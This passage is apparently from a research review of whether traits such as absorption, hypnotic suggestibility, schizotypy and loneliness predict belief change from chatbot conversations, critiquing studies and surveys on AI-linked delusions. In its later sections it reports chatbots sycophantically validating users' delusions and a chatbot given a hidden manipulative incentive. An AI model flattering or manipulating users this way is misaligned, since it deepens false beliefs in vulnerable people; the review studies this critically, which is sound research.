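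The stranger items are a problem when the scale is used to predict unusual beliefs. A person who often senses invisible presences is presumably more likely to sense one in a chatbot, but the two experiences are so similar that the first would be little more than an earlier report of the second. Researchers could drop those items and test whether the remaining ones, such as those about enjoying clouds and plays, predict anything on their own.

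Absorption correlates with hypnotic suggestibility at about 0.3, so it accounts for roughly 9% of the variation. In 1986, Council, Kirsch and Hafner found this correlation when people filled in the absorption questionnaire as part of a hypnosis study, but not when they filled it in elsewhere. They suggested that the questionnaire changes what people expect. Somebody who has just agreed that they get lost in films may conclude that hypnosis will work on them, and this expectation makes them respond.

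*Contextual influences on the relationship between absorption and hypnotic ability* replicated the difference between settings in a sample of 88 students, but found no such difference for a questionnaire about dissociation (feeling detached from oneself or one's surroundings). The explanation doesn't easily account for this, because questions about feeling detached should also give people ideas about how they will respond to hypnosis. Barnier and McConkey (1999), in *Absorption, hypnotizability and context*, compared two settings that had nothing to do with hypnosis. The correlation was 0.24 when people completed the absorption scale alongside questionnaires about imagery and imagination, and 0.09 when they completed it alone at the start of a class. Only the higher correlation was statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that the two differ. Telling them apart would take around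 660 people in each setting. Still, the results as a whole make it hard to treat 0.3 as a fixed correlation between the two traits.

The same thing could easily happen in research on chatbots. If participants answer 34 questions about getting lost in experiences just before talking with a chatbot, the questions themselves could produce a correlation between absorption and belief change.

Fantasy proneness, a tendency to spend much of one's life in vivid daydreams, is closely related to absorption. Sheryl Wilson and Theodore Barber described it in 1983 after interviewing women who responded exceptionally well to hypnosis, nearly all of whom were intense fantasisers. Selecting participants for their response to hypnosis made the link between fantasy proneness and hypnotic suggestibility look very strong. Steven Jay Lynn and Judith Rhue instead selected students who were prone to fantasy, and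 found a much weaker link.

#### Hearing God

The best evidence that absorption matters outside hypnosis comes from research on religion. The anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann spent years with evangelical congregations in the United States whose members expect God to speak to them. In *The Absorption Hypothesis* (2010), Luhrmann, Nusbaum and Thisted reported that congregants who scored higher on absorption had sharper mental images and more unusual spiritual experiences, which for some included hearing God's voice. Those who prayed more also had more of these experiences.

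Practice seems to be part of the cause. In a later experiment, Luhrmann and her colleagues randomly assigned Christians to spend a month either praying while vividly imagining scenes from the Gospels or listening to recorded lectures about the Gospels. Those who prayed this way reported more vivid mental imagery and more unusual sensory experiences.

In *Sensing the presence of gods and spirits across cultures and faiths* (2021), Luhrmann and colleagues studied more than 2,000 people in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu. Absorption, a way of paying attention, predicted who reported vivid experiences of gods and spirits. So did porosity, the belief that thoughts and spirits can pass between the mind and the world. Each predicted these reports independently of the other.

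Absorption predicted how vividly the American congregants experienced God, but most of them already believed in him, so the finding doesn't show that absorption predicts who will convert. Research on psychedelic drugs has the same limitation. In *Naturalistic psilocybin use is associated with persisting improvements in mental health*, absorption correlated at 0.32 with how mystical people found the experience and at 0.01 with how difficult they found it. These studies are good evidence that absorption intensifies experiences people want or expect, but they leave open whether it also makes people adopt new beliefs.

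#### Getting lost in a story

Research on stories is more directly relevant to belief change. Psychologists call being lost in a narrative "transportation." In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), Melanie Green and Timothy Brock had people read a story about a psychiatric patient who kills a child in a shopping mall. Readers who felt more transported agreed more with beliefs the story implied, such as that psychiatric patients should have less freedom, and they noticed fewer false notes in the text. Telling people the story was fiction did not make them less transported.

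Green and Brock propose that transported readers have little attention or motivation left to argue back. That would make stories quite different from debates, where the listener is looking for flaws. However, their main results are correlations between transportation and belief, and people who already feared psychiatric patients may have found the story more gripping. Transportation is also a state that a particular story produces, not a trait. People high in absorption should enter it more readily, since the absorption scale measures this tendency, but a dull story will transport hardly anyone.

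### From suggestion to chatbots

Long conversations with a chatbot can look rather like hypnosis. The user is often alone, attends to one thing for hours, and reads fluent text that adapts to every reply. This resemblance suggests an argument that suggestible people are more at risk:

1. People differ in how strongly they respond to suggestion, and the differences last for years.
2. Suggestion works without a hypnotist or an induction, so it could work in a chat window.
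3. In long conversations, chatbots make suggestions of the kind that hypnosis scales measure.
4. The experiences that people have in response to suggestions change what they believe.
5. Therefore, long conversations with chatbots change the beliefs of suggestible people more than those of others.

There is strong evidence that people differ stably in hypnotic suggestibility, and decent evidence that they don't need to be hypnotized to respond to suggestions. Zahedi and colleagues cite studies in which a hypnotic induction added little or nothing to people's responses. Recorded suggestions also work about as well as live ones. When Palfi and colleagues retested 71 students, those who listened to a recording alone at home scored 3.13 out of 10, and those who came to the university scored 3.44. But all these people had volunteered to try spoken suggestions. Chatbot users usually haven't agreed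 to anything similar, and they read the replies unless they use a voice mode.

The claim that chatbots make the right kind of suggestion is harder to defend. A hypnotist giving a direct suggestion tells people what they are about to experience, and they respond by experiencing it. A chatbot arguing for a tax policy gives reasons and facts, with nothing to experience. Sycophancy doesn't fit either, because the user supplies the idea and the chatbot agrees with it, which puts the chatbot in the role of the hypnotic subject. *Automatic Minds* (2025) compares hypnotic states with the way language models process text, but this comparison provides no evidence about which users are suggestible.

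Chatbots can ask leading questions, such as whether a user has noticed the same number appearing everywhere. Susceptibility to such questions is called interrogative suggestibility, and hypnosis scales barely predict it. *Differences in Immediate and Delayed Suggestibility Among Children With Dyslexia and Controls* describes a model in which people give in to leading questions when they are uncertain, trust the questioner and believe they ought to know the answer. All three conditions could hold for someone discussing half-remembered events with a chatbot they rely on. An argument based on interrogative suggestibility would therefore be more promising than the one based on hypnosis.

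It is also doubtful that suggested experiences lead to changes in belief. People who feel a mosquito during a hypnosis test know that someone suggested it, so they have little reason to think it was real. Hypnotic suggestibility does not even clearly predict who benefits from hypnosis as a therapy. *Hypnotic suggestibility as a moderator of treatment response* (2026) examined a hypnosis-based group treatment for depression and concluded that suggestibility may be neither necessary nor sufficient for improvement. The analysis was exploratory, the participants had mild symptoms, and the study concerned mood rather than belief. But if suggestibility does not clearly predict lasting change when a therapist deliberately uses suggestion, we should be cautious about expecting it to predict lasting change from conversations with a chatbot that is not deliberately using suggestion.

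An experience is more likely to change a person's beliefs when they can't easily check it. People can look around and see that an imaginary mosquito isn't there, but they can't check for a spirit that way.

### Arguing about a fact

How well the argument applies depends on the kind of conversation. In the standard procedure that Costello and colleagues build on, a person names a conspiracy theory they believe, explains the evidence for it, and rates their confidence in an AI-written summary of their view. The AI then answers their specific reasons with counterevidence over several turns.

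Hypnotic suggestibility has almost no way to affect belief in these conversations, because the AI never tells participants what they will feel and contradicts them instead of inviting them to imagine something. Costello and colleagues point out that explaining a belief can itself prompt people to reflect or expose gaps in their understanding, so some of the change may come from the participants' own thinking. Absorption seems equally irrelevant, unless people high in absorption read more attentively.

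Interrogative suggestibility is a more plausible predictor, since its shift score measures how readily people change an answer after hearing that it is wrong. But the trait should matter most when people are unsure, and participants in the conspiracy experiments started out about 80% confident. It also largely reflects compliance, so it might predict who politely concedes to the AI rather than who changes their mind. Hypnotic suggestibility will probably show an interaction close to zero.

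### Months of mystical role-play

A user might return every night to a story in which the chatbot plays an awakening spirit and the user is its chosen messenger. The chatbot writes that the user may feel warmth in their chest when the spirit is near. This is a direct suggestion in the technical sense, and the user wants it to work. Repeating this for months resembles Luhrmann's imaginative prayer more than a debate. The user knows at first that the story is fiction, but Green and Brock's results suggest that knowing this does little to prevent immersion. If the warmth comes, the user may take it as evidence that the spirit exists.

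So each step of the argument is at least plausible here. Absorption is probably a better candidate than hypnotic suggestibility because it concerns what people do spontaneously, not only how they respond to instructions. But other explanations could account for the same outcome.

Some people interpret ordinary events in a spiritual way without any suggested experience. In *From chatbots to astral intelligences*, Treasure (2025) describes a British father, called William in the paper, who came to see YouTube recommendations and glitches on his phone as signs from a higher power. When an advert for a holiday destination seemed to be another sign, he asked for unpaid leave to go there. His boss refused, so he quit and went anyway. Nothing spiritually significant happened on the trip, but afterwards he was still looking to his phone for signs. Porosity explains this better than suggestibility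 does, because nobody had told William what he would feel, and he kept his belief even though he didn't have the experience he hoped for. William's case involves recommendation algorithms, but Treasure argues that chatbots encourage the same way of thinking, often in people with no signs of psychosis.

Another possibility is exposure. People who love getting lost in stories presumably spend more time on role-play, so more of them could end up with mystical beliefs without being any more susceptible.

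A person's relationship with the chatbot may also affect belief change. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) compared corrections from a social chatbot with corrections from an expert or a webpage. When the chatbot corrected itself, people who had disclosed more to it changed their beliefs more, with a correlation of 0.38. The correlations were −0.12 for the expert and −0.02 for the webpage. Judging from the reported p-values, each group had only about 33 people, and with groups that small the difference between the chatbot and the webpage is not statistically significant. If the pattern holds up, a close bond with a chatbot could make people seem suggestible even if they respond to a hypnotist no more than average.

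### Testing the argument

No published study seems to have measured people's hypnotic suggestibility or absorption and then tested how much a chatbot changed their beliefs. Any link between these traits and belief change with chatbots is therefore an inference from older psychology research.

Researchers already run experiments that could include measures of hypnotic suggestibility and absorption. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), participants answered questions about their personality and values, rated a belief from 0 to 100, talked with GPT-4o for five to ten turns, and then rated the belief again. In some conversations, the chatbot had a hidden incentive. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) used a similar design with a manipulative chatbot, and recorded how much people trusted AI assistants and relied on them for advice. An absorption questionnaire would add a few minutes to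 such a study. The Phenomenological Control Scale takes longer, but the German participants typically finished the whole online session in 16 minutes.

To avoid the problem that Council and colleagues found, researchers should measure the traits weeks earlier, in a seemingly separate study. They could then randomly assign people to hear the same claim in a factual argument or an immersive story, with control conversations for each. If the argument from suggestion is right, the traits should predict belief change after the story but not after the factual argument. If they predict it equally well after both, compliance or general persuadability would be a better explanation.

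Such a study would have to be large, because unreliable measures weaken correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of trait × reliability of belief change)

A true correlation of 0.2 would be observed as about 0.12 if reliability were 0.77 for the trait, as in the Sussex-Waterloo ratings, and 0.5 for belief change, which is a generous assumption. Detecting that correlation after one kind of conversation would take around 500 people. Showing that it is larger after a story than after a factual argument, where it might be zero, would take roughly 1,000 people for each kind of conversation.

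A single session would still be a poor imitation of months of role-play, and an ethics committee is unlikely to let researchers spend months persuading participants that they are a spirit's chosen messenger. Researchers could instead follow people who choose this kind of role-play themselves. They would need to measure absorption before the belief forms, because someone who has come to feel a presence in the chatbot may answer "true" to the item about sensing presences for that reason alone.

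## Schizotypy and psychosis risk

Schizotypy includes experiences such as sensing invisible presences or finding hidden messages in ordinary events. It correlates with unusual beliefs much more strongly than the Big Five traits do. In surveys, people who score high on closely related questionnaires use chatbots more often and report more delusion-like experiences with them. But these surveys did not measure beliefs before and after a conversation, so they don't show whether chatbots change these people's minds more than other people's.

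### The dimensions of schizotypy

*Latent Profile Analysis of Schizotypy and Paranormal Belief* describes three dimensions of schizotypy. The positive dimension covers odd beliefs, unusual perceptions and suspiciousness. "Positive" means the presence of something most people lack, not that it is good. The negative dimension covers blunted emotions and a lack of interest in other people, and the disorganised dimension covers muddled thinking and behaviour. Someone who is withdrawn and joyless but holds ordinary beliefs can therefore have a high total score. Researchers still debate whether three is the right number of dimensions, but they have consistently replicated the positive and negative ones.

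The brief Schizotypal Personality Questionnaire (SPQ-B) has 22 yes-or-no items. Eight are about perceptions and beliefs, eight about relationships, and six about disorganisation. One of the perception items is about sensing a person or force nearby when nobody is visible, much like the absorption scale's item on presences. The short form of the Oxford-Liverpool Inventory of Feelings and Experiences (O-LIFE) has 43 items. Its subscale for the negative dimension, called introvertive anhedonia, includes the question "Do you feel very close to your friends?", where "no" adds to the score. The O-LIFE also has a subscale for impulsive and antisocial behaviour, which the three-dimensional account leaves out.

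The 21-item Peters Delusions Inventory covers only delusion-like beliefs. *Robust averaging of emotional faces and its association with psychotic-like experiences* gives the example of an item about feeling that things on TV or in magazines were written especially for you. People who say yes to an item then rate how distressing the belief is, how often they think about it and how convinced they are that it is true. The conviction rating could be useful in chatbot research because a person could give it before and after a conversation.

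### Schizotypy, psychosis risk and schizophrenia

Schizotypy is a personality trait, whereas schizophrenia is a disorder that a clinician diagnoses. Many people who score high on schizotypy never become ill. Psychosis risk refers to mild or early symptoms that make a later psychotic disorder more likely, and these usually appear between the late teens and the mid-twenties. Someone who has happily believed in telepathy since childhood may score high on schizotypy without being at much risk. But if a person began hearing faint voices last month and finds them frightening, they may be at risk whatever their personality was like before.

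A psychosis risk score is a less convincing example of a stable trait because it can change within months, and heavy chatbot use could conceivably raise it.

Researchers disagree about whether schizotypy is a continuum. In the quasi-dimensional model, only the minority of people who inherited a particular vulnerability to schizophrenia have true schizotypy. In the fully dimensional model, schizotypy varies across the whole population, much as height does, and schizophrenia is a separate breakdown. *Variations in Well-Being as a Function of Paranormal Belief and Psychopathological Symptoms* (Dagnall, Denovan and Drinkwater, 2022) adopts the fully dimensional model and points out that it fits the fact that many high scorers stay well. This is weak evidence, because the quasi-dimensional model also allows for people who carry the vulnerability but never develop a disorder.

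Whether schizotypy is a continuum or marks out a distinct group affects how researchers should look for differences in belief change. Suppose the tenth of the population with the highest schizotypy scores is a distinct group, and a conversation moves this group by 30 points and everyone else by 10. If researchers compare the top half of scorers with the bottom half, the averages will be 14 and 10, so a 20-point difference would look like a 4-point one. If schizotypy is a continuum, splitting the sample in half would hide much less.

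### Links with paranormal and conspiracy beliefs

The positive dimension accounts for most of the link between schizotypy and belief in the paranormal. Dagnall and colleagues surveyed 4,402 British adults with the O-LIFE. Paranormal belief correlated at 0.55 with unusual experiences (the positive dimension), 0.30 with cognitive disorganisation and 0.03 with introvertive anhedonia. The anhedonia subscale isn't very reliable, but correcting for this would raise its correlation only to about 0.04.

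Part of the 0.55 comes from the questionnaire itself, because its unusual experiences subscale covers magical thinking, and people who believe in magic will score higher on a scale of paranormal belief.

Unusual beliefs don't necessarily come with poor mental health. A group of 800 people in the same survey had strong paranormal beliefs and many unusual experiences, but only moderate scores for depression and other problems. Their well-being was not reduced, unlike that of the 688 people who scored high on everything. Dagnall, Drinkwater and colleagues (2024) later surveyed 2,362 British adults for *Variations in positive well-being* and found that people with stronger paranormal beliefs reported more meaning in their lives.

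In pooled studies, belief in conspiracy theories correlates with schizotypy at nearly 0.4, and with each of the Big Five traits at less than 0.1. *The Association Between Schizotypal Components and Conspiracist Beliefs Through Cognitive Mediators* (Barron, Furnham and colleagues, 2018) reports that earlier research linked conspiracy beliefs mainly to odd or magical thinking, and more weakly to ideas of reference, the feeling that unrelated events are about oneself. However, *Measuring Individual Differences in Generic Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories Across Cultures* reports medium-sized correlations between a general conspiracy mentality and every subscale of the Schizotypal Personality Questionnaire, so it is less clear that the positive dimension of schizotypy alone explains the link.

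Schizotypy seems to predict belief in the paranormal better than belief in false stories generally. Dagnall, Denovan and colleagues (2017), in *Urban Legends and Paranormal Beliefs*, asked 222 people how true they thought seven urban legends were and measured their problems with reality testing, the ability to distinguish what comes from one's own mind from what comes from outside. After controlling for these problems, the perceptual and belief items of the SPQ-B no longer significantly predicted belief in the legends, but they still predicted belief in the paranormal. A sample this small could have missed a weak association with the legends. If the pattern is right, schizotypy might matter when a chatbot discusses spirits but make little difference when it repeats a mundane false rumour.

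All these correlations describe what people already believed. An experiment could even find that people high in schizotypy are harder to persuade of supernatural claims, because their belief in those claims may already be near the top of the scale.

### Suggestibility

In *Predicting Psychotic-Like Experiences during Sensory Deprivation* (2015), Daniel and Mason compared 24 people from the top 10% of 562 students and staff on a scale of hallucination proneness, which they treat as a measure of schizotypy, with 22 from the bottom 20%. On the Gudjonsson scale of interrogative suggestibility, the top group went along with an average of 4.46 of the 15 misleading questions about a story, and the bottom group with 2.18. The groups remembered the story about equally well, so differences in memory don't explain the gap.

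Leaving out the middle 70% exaggerates how closely two traits are related. Comparing the high and low scorers gives a correlation of about 0.4. If hallucination proneness follows a bell curve, the same gap implies a correlation of roughly 0.27 across everyone who answered the questionnaire. With so few people, the true figure could easily be 0.1 or 0.4. The high scorers were also more anxious and about seven years younger on average, and either difference could have contributed to the gap.

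In the study's main experiment, hallucination proneness predicted the level of psychosis-like experiences but not how much they increased overall. Participants sat alone for 25 minutes in a dark, silent room, then rated how many psychosis-like experiences they had there. After about 20 minutes of other tasks, they rated their normal state. Participants high in hallucination proneness averaged 43.0 normally and 53.9 in the room, a rise of 10.9, while those low in it went from 17.6 to 29.6, a rise of 12.0. Perceptual distortions did rise more in the high group, by 8.5 points compared with 5.9. The groups did not differ significantly in how much their delusional thinking changed, the outcome closest to belief. Daniel and Mason call hallucination proneness the best predictor of the increase, but their regression predicted scores in the room, not the change.

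Daniel and Mason also conclude that suggestibility did not explain people's experiences in the room. The correlation was 0.30, which missed the strict significance threshold they used because they were testing many correlations. With only 46 people, missing that threshold is hardly evidence of no relationship.

The evidence linking schizotypy to hypnotic suggestibility is weaker. *Hypnotizability and Disordered Personality Styles in Cluster A Personality Disorders* compared 115 healthy students with 36 patients who had paranoid, schizoid or schizotypal personality disorders. The patients passed an average of 6.61 of the 12 hypnotic suggestions, and the students 5.55. But only four of the patients had schizotypal personality disorder. Another 28 had schizoid personality disorder, whose main feature is extreme social isolation, so they resemble people high in negative schizotypy.

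The patients' advantage came mostly from suggestions about movement, such as an arm becoming too stiff to bend. They did no better than students at hearing a suggested voice (11% passed, compared with 9% of students) or a mosquito (53% compared with 60%). Patients who passed the voice suggestion tended to have lower schizotypal scores than those who didn't, but only four passed. The published figures are also hard to reconcile, because 31% of patients and 20% of students fell in the lowest band of hypnotic suggestibility. The patients could still have the higher average only if nearly all of them scored at the top of their band.

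### Psychosis risk and chatbot use

*Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) is the most detailed survey of psychosis risk and chatbot use. Buck and Maheux recruited 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 through the online platform Prolific in July 2025. After they removed people who failed attention checks or skipped too many questions, 952 remained, of whom 846 had used generative AI.

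Participants completed the brief Prodromal Questionnaire (PQ-B), reporting which of 21 possible early symptoms of psychosis they had experienced and how distressing each was. Buck and Maheux put everyone with a distress score of 20 or more in an elevated-risk group, which contained 28% of the sample. People who score this high are more likely to be found at risk in a clinical interview, but the score is not a diagnosis. The great majority of such a large group will presumably never develop psychosis.

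People who had used AI had almost the same average risk score as people who had never used it (13.9 and 13.1). Risk scores did differ with how often people used AI and how they saw it.

| Share of AI users who… | Low risk (605 people) | Elevated risk (241 people) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| use a chatbot several times a day | 9.9% | 22.0% | 2.56 |
| start six or more conversations on days they use one | 9.5% | 18.0% | 2.10 |
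| used one on the day of the survey | 30.5% | 42.7% | 1.70 |
| usually spend over 30 minutes per session | 10.4% | 13.3% | 1.32 (not significant) |
| see AI as a therapist | 22.0% | 46.5% | 3.08 |
| see AI as a romantic partner | 2.6% | 6.6% | 2.62 |
| see AI as a friend | 28.9% | 50.6% | 2.52 |
| see AI as a companion | 33.4% | 46.9% | 1.76 |

People at elevated risk of psychosis were about twice as likely to see AI as a therapist, although the odds ratio of 3.08 could be misread as three times as likely. The paper's abstract lists spending more than 30 minutes per session among the significant differences, but the results do not support this. The margin of error for session length is still wide enough to include twice the odds. Reports of AI-associated delusions might suggest that long conversations matter more than frequent ones. If so, the survey provides little evidence about the kind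 of exposure that matters most.

Risk scores correlated positively with every reason for using AI. The correlation was strongest for emotional support (0.33), followed by dating and sexuality (0.23), automating tasks (0.15), and learning (0.14).

Buck and Maheux then asked how much people agreed with 16 statements about delusion-like experiences with AI. In the elevated-risk group, for example, 17.8% said they had discovered hidden or secret truths through AI, and 17.0% said AI gives them facts about how others are working to harm them. In the low-risk group, the figures were 3.6% and 3.1%. Scores on this scale correlated at 0.40 with psychosis risk, so each accounts for about 16% of the variation in the other.

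Even in the elevated-risk group, most people rejected most of the statements. Their average score was 36 on a scale from 16 to 80, where answering "neither agree nor disagree" to every statement would score 48. The correlation with psychosis risk was 0.28 within the elevated-risk group and 0.11 within the low-risk group. Weaker correlations would be expected because each group covers only part of the range of risk scores, so they do not show that the elevated-risk group is a distinct kind of person.

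#### Exposure, content and belief change

This survey measures exposure and what people discuss with chatbots, but it cannot measure belief change because everyone answered it only once. Someone who has believed for years that the neighbours are spying on them might ask a chatbot how people could do this and get a list of methods. They could then honestly agree that AI helps them learn how people are spying on them, even if their confidence in the belief had not changed. Someone whom a chatbot had convinced last week would give the same answer.

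Heavier use can explain only part of the difference between the groups. If only people who use chatbots several times a day had delusion-like experiences with them, and these users were equally likely to have them whatever their psychosis risk, the elevated-risk group would report such experiences about 2.2 times as often, because its share of heavy users is about 2.2 times as large. The actual ratio for discovering hidden truths is about five. Frequency is a crude measure of exposure, but this gap suggests that the groups also differ in some other way, such as what they talk about, how susceptible they are, or what they already believed.

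Buck and Maheux say they cannot tell whether psychosis risk leads to AI use, AI use affects symptoms, or something else causes both. Following the same people over several months would help establish which came first, but not whether people at elevated risk are more susceptible.

### Overlap between the questionnaires

A correlation between the PQ-B and the AI scale is partly guaranteed because they cover nearly the same thing. The PQ-B has an item on feeling watched by other people, and the AI scale has an item on being monitored by somebody using AI. A person who feels watched in general has reason to agree with both, even if a chatbot has had no influence on them.

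If general suspicion and odd beliefs were the only thing connecting the two questionnaires, the expected correlation would be:

r(PQ-B, AI scale) = r(PQ-B, general beliefs) × r(AI scale, general beliefs)

Two correlations of 0.63 would produce the observed 0.40, since 0.63 × 0.63 is about 0.40. Correlations that high are plausible for questionnaires with such similar content. Buck and Maheux acknowledge that the measures may overlap, and designed some of the statements to capture ways AI might help maintain existing delusions.

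Careless answers could add to the correlation. Someone who answers the PQ-B at random will probably land in the elevated-risk group, and will agree with each AI statement about 40% of the time, because two of the five answers count as agreement. If 25 such people had passed the attention checks, they would raise that group's agreement with every statement by about four percentage points. This would matter most for the rarest experiences, which 13% or 14% of the group reported.

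Several statements could also be true. Companies do use data about their users to influence events, and chatbots with a memory of past conversations do treat each user differently. In the low-risk group, 14.7% agreed that AI is at its core an attempt by powerful people to control the world, which is a political view, while only 2.8% agreed that others are using AI to harm them personally. *Why conspiracy theorists are not always paranoid* (2022) found that conspiracy beliefs and paranoia form separate factors, predicted by different psychological traits, so a single score for both could hide which one is associated with psychosis risk.

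Researchers could estimate the overlap by giving some participants the same statements with "television" or "search engines" in place of "AI". If psychosis risk correlated just as strongly with delusion-like experiences of television, there would be little reason to think that the link was specific to chatbots.

### Delusion-proneness and seeing AI as conscious

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, found even stronger correlations in an international survey. In CIP's *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities*, 1,055 people completed the Peters Delusions Inventory and several questionnaires about chatbots. Delusion-proneness correlated at 0.52 with seeing AI as able to sense or perceive things, 0.45 with compulsive use, 0.42 with hiding that use from family and therapists, and 0.37 with asking AI to validate beliefs that other people had dismissed.

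Overlap is a problem here too. The 0.52 could mean that people who find personal messages in magazines also find them in a chatbot's replies. CIP measured participants' loneliness and their general tendency to see human qualities in nonhuman things, but analysed only two variables at a time. Its analysis therefore can't show how much of the correlation would remain among people equally inclined to see minds in cars or trees. CIP calls the sample only "semi-representative".

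The survey's closest measure of belief change is a question about whether AI makes people more certain of their important beliefs. Among respondents, 44.5% said it does, compared with 38.5% for social media, and only 4.8% said AI makes them doubt those beliefs. These are people's impressions of their own certainty, and CIP doesn't report whether delusion-prone users were more likely to say AI had made them more certain.

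Delusion-proneness also correlated at 0.39 with feeling patronised by the AI's support and at 0.37 with being suspicious of it, so these users may not simply accept whatever agrees with them. Some suspicious people may distrust a flattering chatbot for the same reason they distrust everyone else. If so, the odd thinking in positive schizotypy could make sycophancy more persuasive while the paranoia makes it less so, and a total score that combines the two might show no effect on belief change.

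### Studies that follow beliefs or test them

Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's existing vulnerabilities interact with sycophancy and other chatbot features to produce delusional thinking. If they are right, b3 should be above zero, at least for sycophantic conversations. They don't test this, and nobody else seems to have either. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis, of which six were conceptual and one used simulated users.

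The chatbots in that simulation were especially likely to reinforce delusions that the simulated user only hinted at. A chatbot may suggest professional help in response to an openly bizarre claim but reply encouragingly to a vague remark about meaningful coincidences. People high in schizotypy could therefore receive more validation than either people with severe symptoms or people who never bring up such ideas. The trait would then change the conversation itself, so a difference in belief afterwards would not show that the same conversation affects these people more.

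*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) followed chat logs over time from people with delusional beliefs, many of them about a sentient chatbot. The users endorsed delusions in 15.3% of their messages and the chatbots in 28.6% of theirs. A statistical model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fit the logs much better than one in which only users influenced chatbots. This is good evidence of a feedback loop in these conversations. But all the users had delusional beliefs, so the study cannot show which traits distinguish them from people who had similar conversations and stayed sceptical.

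Experiments can recruit people without selecting them for their delusions. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a rule while talking with an AI agent. The default behaviour of a popular chatbot made them more confident but brought them no closer to the right answer. Researchers could easily add a schizotypy questionnaire to this kind of task. People have no strong prior feelings about an arbitrary rule, so the results would be easier to interpret than those for a belief about spirits, and the risk of harm would be much lower.

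People may also develop delusions in conversations with AI without having any vulnerable trait. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a user who updates beliefs exactly according to probability theory, and finds that a sycophantic chatbot can still lead this user into false certainty. The simulation shows that bad reasoning isn't necessary, but it doesn't measure how many of the people who develop delusions reason well.

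A simpler calculation shows how schizotypy could matter even if everyone responds to evidence in the same way. Suppose a user doesn't realise that the chatbot agrees with everybody, and treats each agreeing reply as independent evidence that multiplies the odds of a claim by 1.5:

odds after n replies = starting odds × 1.5ⁿ

If two people give every AI reply the same weight, one who starts out 1% confident in a claim could be about 37% confident after ten replies, while one who starts at 5% would be about 75% confident. The second person's confidence rises by 70 points, about twice the first person's 36. People high in schizotypy tend to start out more open to unusual claims, so they could look about twice as susceptible on a 0-to-100 scale for this reason alone. Researchers can check for this by comparing people who start with the same confidence, or by measuring the change in log odds,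 which would be identical for these two people.

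## Loneliness and the need for attachment

Schizotypy might affect belief change through the ideas people bring to a chatbot. Loneliness could affect it even in people with ordinary ideas, because it may influence how much they talk to the chatbot, how they see it, and who else hears about a new belief. Lonely people seem to turn to chatbots for company, but nobody appears to have tested whether the same conversation changes lonely people's beliefs more than other people's.

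### Loneliness, isolation and insecure attachment

Loneliness is the gap a person feels between the social contact they have and the contact they want. It differs from isolation, which is a lack of contact that an outsider could count, and a person can have either without the other. For example, a student who eats with twenty people every evening may still be lonely.

Attachment theory began as an account of how infants bond with their caregivers, and psychologists later extended it to adults' close relationships. Insecure attachment in adults includes attachment anxiety and attachment avoidance. Adults high in attachment anxiety fear that people they love will leave, and want a lot of reassurance. Those high in attachment avoidance keep others at a distance.

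| | Common questionnaire | What it asks, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | UCLA Loneliness Scale | How often you feel you lack companionship |
| Isolation | Lubben Social Network Scale | How many friends you hear from at least once a month |
| Attachment anxiety | Experiences in Close Relationships | Whether you worry about being abandoned |

The third version of the UCLA scale, which Daniel Russell published in 1996, has 20 questions and never uses the word "lonely". People rate from 1 (never) to 4 (always) how often they feel, for example, that others are around them but not with them. Total scores range from 20 to 80. Chatbot researchers often shorten or adapt the scale, so scores from different studies aren't always comparable. Banks and Li (2026), for instance, used only seven negatively worded items in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* and asked how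 much people agreed with them.

People can also become attached to a chatbot, whatever their usual attachment style. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) argues that users of AI companions show all the usual signs of attachment: they want to stay close to the companion, feel distress when they lose it, turn to it for comfort, and draw confidence from it in the rest of their lives. He considers the evidence for the last sign tentative. In research he describes, users of the companion app Replika felt closer to their AI than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships.

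### A trait or a passing state

Loneliness is partly a trait. Russell found a correlation of 0.73 between UCLA Loneliness Scale scores a year apart, which makes them about as stable as scores on many personality measures. But loneliness can change within minutes. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) measured it before and after a single chat, and over a week of daily use. De Freitas, one of its authors, reports that chatting with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking with a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube. The relief did not build up over the week.

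The timing of loneliness measurements matters for prediction. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes interviews in which people often said they had turned to AI companions during a period of loneliness, grief or relationship breakdown. A questionnaire from the previous year would miss the loneliness of someone whose partner died last month. If current loneliness correlates at 0.2 with belief change, and last year's loneliness matters only through its 0.73 correlation with current loneliness, last year's score would correlate with belief change at about 0.15 (0.73 × 0.2). Detecting that link would take around 370 people instead of 200.

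Measuring loneliness after the conversation would be worse. If chatbots comfort the people they influence most, those people could look less lonely than everyone else by the end.

### Whether loneliness leads to chatbot use or follows it

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. They found some evidence that social chatbot use predicts loneliness and vice versa, but on different measures. When people used chatbots more for social purposes, they later scored higher on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

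This would make sense if a lasting lack of connection leads people to use chatbots, and heavier use then affects a more changeable feeling. However, Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution. The difference between the two measures could easily be due to chance.

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI published a four-week randomised trial in 2025. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and assigned each person to one of nine conditions. Each condition combined a way of communicating (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, impersonal or on any subject the person liked). The researchers measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

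Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but tended to make them less dependent on the chatbot. The voice versions initially seemed to leave people less lonely and dependent than text did, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. People who used the chatbot more were also lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less. But people chose how long to use it beyond the required minimum, so those who were already lonelier may have used it more.

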